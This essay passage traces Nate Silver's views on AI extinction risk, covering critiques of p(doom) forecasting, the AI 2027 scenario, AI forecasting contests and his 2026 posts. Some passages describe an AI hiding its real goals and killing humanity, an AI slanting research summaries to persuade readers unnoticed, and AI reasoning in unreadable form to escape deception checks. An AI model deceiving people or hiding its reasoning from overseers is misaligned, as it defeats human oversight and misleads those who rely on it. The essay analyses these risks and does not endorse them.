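The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people may make such forecasts, but think governments shouldn't base policy on them. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones and use physics to calculate how large it would have to be. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases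 and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can only guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic forecasting record, however good, could show who is good at estimating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same, except that he says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then only slightly, while luck affects both their scores a lot. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

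The number of forecasts needed falls as the floor rises, roughly with the floor's fourth power. For a forecaster who never goes below 5 percent, the bottom of Silver's range, the same formula gives over 100,000 forecasts. That is still unattainable in practice, given that the institute had scored only 38 XPT questions by mid-2025. So no one can tell from Silver's long record on elections whether 5 percent is too high.

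Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of surveys, writing that polling researchers and presenting the aggregate "is misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers". By that standard, policymakers should ignore the most likely source of Silver's range. If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, whereas Silver chose the experts.

Their case is less even-handed than it looks. They list reasons why forecasts might be too high but set aside reasons why they might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI should carry the burden of proof. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about existential risk. As one of their readers pointed out, uncertainty is a reason to doubt low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody can estimate the danger,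 policies need to work reasonably well whether it turns out to be high or negligible.

The best reply to them is that governments can't avoid such estimates. As Grace argues for AI Impacts, every AI policy already relies on a guess about the future, and usually nobody states the guess. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would remove one hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion. On those assumptions, the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 percent, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower. Stating a number doesn't make it reliable, but it is much easier to challenge than a claim that the risk is serious. People can ask Silver which experts he means, which outcome he is counting and by when.

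This reply works less well for a p(doom) alone than for the estimate in the example, which also includes what the measure would achieve. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers noted that people who give a p(doom) usually don't specify whether it already includes future efforts to prevent the disaster. If humanity were certain to deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme would still be a terrible idea. Silver's 5 to 10 percent has the same problem. A government would need to know how much a particular policy changes the risk, which it can't work out from that figure.

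Harford's criticism in October 2026 was partly about how people use these numbers. In September, millions of people had discovered that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Harford doubts that a "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI. He says people often use forecasts as small talk or to get attention, and that even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. He gives the example of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether mainframes or laptops and games consoles would supply it.

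He is more positive about forecasts that people can check. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Their forecasts put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at under 5 percent. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but forecasts of smaller disasters should give the systems a track record on AI harms specifically. It is unclear how far skill at predicting accidents that kill a thousand people carries over to predicting the end of civilisation.

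## Has Silver revised his estimate since January 2025?

Silver doesn't appear to have published a new p(doom) since January 2025, when he said his was in line with an expert range of 5 to 10 percent. He has often talked and written about AI since then, and his emphasis has changed. In 2025 he mostly argued that AI would transform the world more slowly than the people most worried about it expected. By November 2026 he was accusing the leading labs of going much too fast.

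### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Silver and Maria Konnikova, a psychologist and poker player who co-hosts his podcast Risky Business, spent a whole episode on *AI 2027* (*Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?*, 2025). *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of the next few years by a small group called the AI Futures Project. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Scott Alexander, one of Silver's sources for *On the Edge*.

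In the scenario, AI systems take over most AI research around 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. In one of the scenario's two endings, American and Chinese developers keep racing, and around 2030 an AI that was hiding its real goals kills humanity with chemical agents. In the other, the leading American company slows down and builds AI that shares human interests, and people grow rich but have very little left to do. Silver wasn't sure that even the second ending was utopian.

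He had read a draft around February and given feedback. He called the result "an amazing project" and found it convincing up to 2026. His big criticism was that it left out politics: "where are the human beings in this?" He argued that if everything happens within one presidential term, it matters who the president is, and Donald Trump had just started a trade war with China. Konnikova pointed out that the published version has an unnamed president and vice president, but Silver didn't think the president resembled Trump at all.

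This criticism doesn't clearly imply a lower p(doom). Silver suggested, and said he wasn't joking, that tariffs might be good because they would slow AI. But he also thought they would increase the hostility between the United States and China that drives the race in the scenario. He described the American government as too dysfunctional to plan for any of this, which could slow the building of AI infrastructure but could equally leave nobody in charge of making AI safe.

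Silver expected the public to turn against AI, out of fears he considered mostly valid, and worried that the backlash would produce "dumb types of regulations". The published scenario gives its fictional AI company lower public approval than the draft did, and Silver thought the authors had made that change in response to feedback. He had also told them to expect more bottlenecks, since even someone with the world's fastest computer can lose power at home. He thought politics would often be the slowest part.

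His other doubts were about the technology. He thought AI was already close to general intelligence if that means doing most desk work competently. He didn't assume that AI could reliably go beyond its training data, although he accepted that this might be close to the most likely case. Growth can slow without warning, as Japan's did after the 1980s. He was more sceptical about changes in the physical world, and said he would bet money against developments such as brain uploading and swarms of nanobots on the scenario's schedule. He would start to give them more probability if the timescale were doubled. That would only move the scenario's ending from about 2030 to about 2035, so someone could share all of Silver's doubts about the schedule and still think the risk over the century was high.

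Silver and Konnikova disagreed about whether a deceptive AI could persuade people. Silver thought people would discount what an AI told them, much as a good poker player ignores an opponent's chatter. Konnikova, who has spent time with con artists, replied that the best ones never seem to be selling anything. An AI could slant its summary of a research report without the reader knowing that it was trying to persuade them. Her argument seems stronger for the kind of AI in the scenario, because people would rely on it for advice and have little reason to treat it as an opponent.

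Silver was more worried about some other things. He wanted AI systems to keep reasoning in readable English, because people can't check for deception if the systems think and communicate in strings of numbers. He also thought people who work on AI safety underrate the harm people could do to each other with AI. That danger is mostly outside his 5 to 10 percent estimate, which covers only misaligned AI, so he could become much more worried about it without changing the estimate.

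He also said that today's decisions could become very hard to reverse, as in the Cold War arms race. This is somewhat at odds with what he told Rob Wiblin in 2024, that the world could decide again in ten years.

At the end of the episode, Konnikova said her own p(doom) had gone up slightly. Silver gave no number and joked that he had become more interested in learning Chinese. He had joked earlier that everyone would be dead anyway, "fifty percent likely in this scenario", but that figure seems to refer to the scenario's two endings rather than to his own p(doom).

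### A prediction about forecasting

Three months later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies* (2025), Silver said his 2024 estimate that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters was still "probably about right". The host, Tyler Cowen, expected it to take one to two years.

AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Cowen said he had predicted a year earlier. Silver was less impressed because he suspected that companies had trained their models partly for the test, to gain the prestige of reaching a famous goal, and that the answers might be somewhere in the training data. He also said that a forecaster, unlike someone solving a mathematics problem, has to deal with a world that keeps changing. He compared forecasting to poker, which general-purpose chatbots played very badly at the time.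 Specialised programs played it well, but could take minutes over a calculation that a good player makes implicitly in seconds.

Cowen thought superforecasters were less special than that. He said they have good methods and discipline, but if five of them wrote a five-page prompt for the next OpenAI model, the model would probably match them. Silver doubted that anyone can pass on judgement so easily. His partner is an artist with an excellent eye, and Silver thought he might reach a B+ understanding of art by imitating him. He added that a B+ trader often loses in financial markets.

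It took about a year for the evidence to favour Cowen. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The forecasting contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. An open contest isn't quite the test Silver had in mind, but Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

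So Silver had reason to think AI was well behind when he spoke to Cowen, but he underestimated how quickly it would catch up. Some of his reasons also look weak now. Forecasting questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data, and the situations they cover do keep changing. His point about traders may still hold, since a tie in a tournament doesn't show that AI can beat the people who set prices in a market.

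It's hard to say how much this one miss should count against Silver. He gave a span of years without a probability, so his own method of comparing two forecasters by the odds they gave doesn't apply exactly. If he had given AI a 5 percent chance of drawing level by September 2026 and Cowen had given it 40 percent, the result would favour Cowen by a factor of eight. That is more than the Olympiad result favoured the experts over the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

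The result matters more for how much to trust superforecasters. People listen to them on extinction, where nobody has a track record, because they are unusually good at short-run questions. If that skill is a good reason to listen, forecasts of extinction from equally accurate AI systems deserve about as much weight. Otherwise, there is much less reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimate in the XPT. The tournament already gave some reason to doubt that the skill carries over, since participants' short-run accuracy had almost no relation to their estimates of long-run risk.

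Silver sided with the AI experts on extinction, but he was closer to the superforecasters on the pace of AI progress and, like them, underestimated it. Correcting that error is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't settle whether such AI would be dangerous.

Silver told Cowen that AI had advanced at about the 40th percentile of his expectations from a year earlier, slightly slower than his middle guess. He was also less convinced than before that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, though he doubted he had ever been convinced. He saw a big gap between AI that can do most desk jobs and superintelligence, and thought people were much too quick to assume that the first leads to the second. These views presumably lowered his p(doom) a little, if they changed it at all, but he didn't mention a figure.

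### The interview with Nate Soares

In November 2025 Silver and Konnikova interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that attempts to build superintelligence will destroy humanity. The producers' introduction to Risky Business' *Society is betting on AI* says this might seem extreme when people were complaining about low-quality AI content and the media were talking about a bubble. It adds that Soares is sure enough of his argument to want AI development stopped completely.

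Silver's doubts from earlier in the year are a weak reply to this argument. He had questioned whether AI could gain control of physical resources by about 2030, and whether superintelligence would follow quickly from AI that does desk work. Soares can accept delays in both, because the claim in his title is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, whenever that is.

A p(doom) of 5 to 10 percent is therefore harder to compare with Soares's view than it looks. As with level 10 on Silver's Technological Richter Scale, the figure combines the chance of reaching superintelligence with the chance that it then goes wrong. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of superintelligence and is 95 percent sure it would be fatal has a p(doom) of 9.5 percent. So does someone who thinks superintelligence is certain and gives it a 9.5 percent chance of going wrong, but that person would disagree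 with Soares about nearly everything. Silver is probably much closer to the second person, since he took AI's potential seriously and had judged Yudkowsky overconfident, but he hasn't published the two probabilities separately.

The difference is clearer on policy, because in 2024 Silver argued against policies like a complete stop with no end date.

### The change of tone in 2026

In early 2026 Silver returned to the speed of AI progress in a post called *The singularity won't be gentle*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI changes the world too quickly for people to keep up. He declined to say how likely he had thought a rapid takeoff was before looking at the latest evidence. He placed himself somewhere between AI researchers in Berkeley, many of whom take the possibility very seriously, and political commentators, who tend not to. That position is broad enough to fit a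 p(doom) of 2 percent or 20 percent about as well as one of 5 to 10 percent.

He was more definite about politics and predicted a backlash against AI, as he had on the podcast in April 2025. Silver took up the subject again in 2026 in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, with the writer Jasmine Sun, who had just been on a reporting trip to the Midwest. He praised Sun's work and thought it showed how out of touch Silicon Valley had become with the concerns of the rest of the country. People can dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction, so a backlash could grow without Silver or anyone else changing their p(doom).

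His language became much harsher that autumn. On 24 November, Silver (2026) promoted a new post, *AI is moving way too fast*, by quoting a passage on Substack in which he called the situation "increasingly unhinged". It seemed insane to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were "racing toward recursive superintelligence", AI that keeps improving itself, without a confident plan to control it, let alone align it with broader human interests. He gave no probability in the passage.

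In July 2025, Silver was playing down the idea of an intelligence explosion. He now treats the attempt to cause one as an urgent problem, which is a marked change. But he could think the labs are reckless to try without being confident that they will succeed. The post's title is also consistent with his view in 2024, when he opposed a halt of several decades but left room for shorter delays.

Silver's p(doom) may well have risen, but his anger is a poor guide to how much. Someone's anger at the labs should depend largely on how much of the risk the labs could avoid. A person who thinks a slower pace would cut the risk from 8 percent to 2 percent has more reason to be angry than one who puts it at 15 percent whatever the labs do. Silver may also now expect the danger sooner, which wouldn't change an estimate with no date attached.
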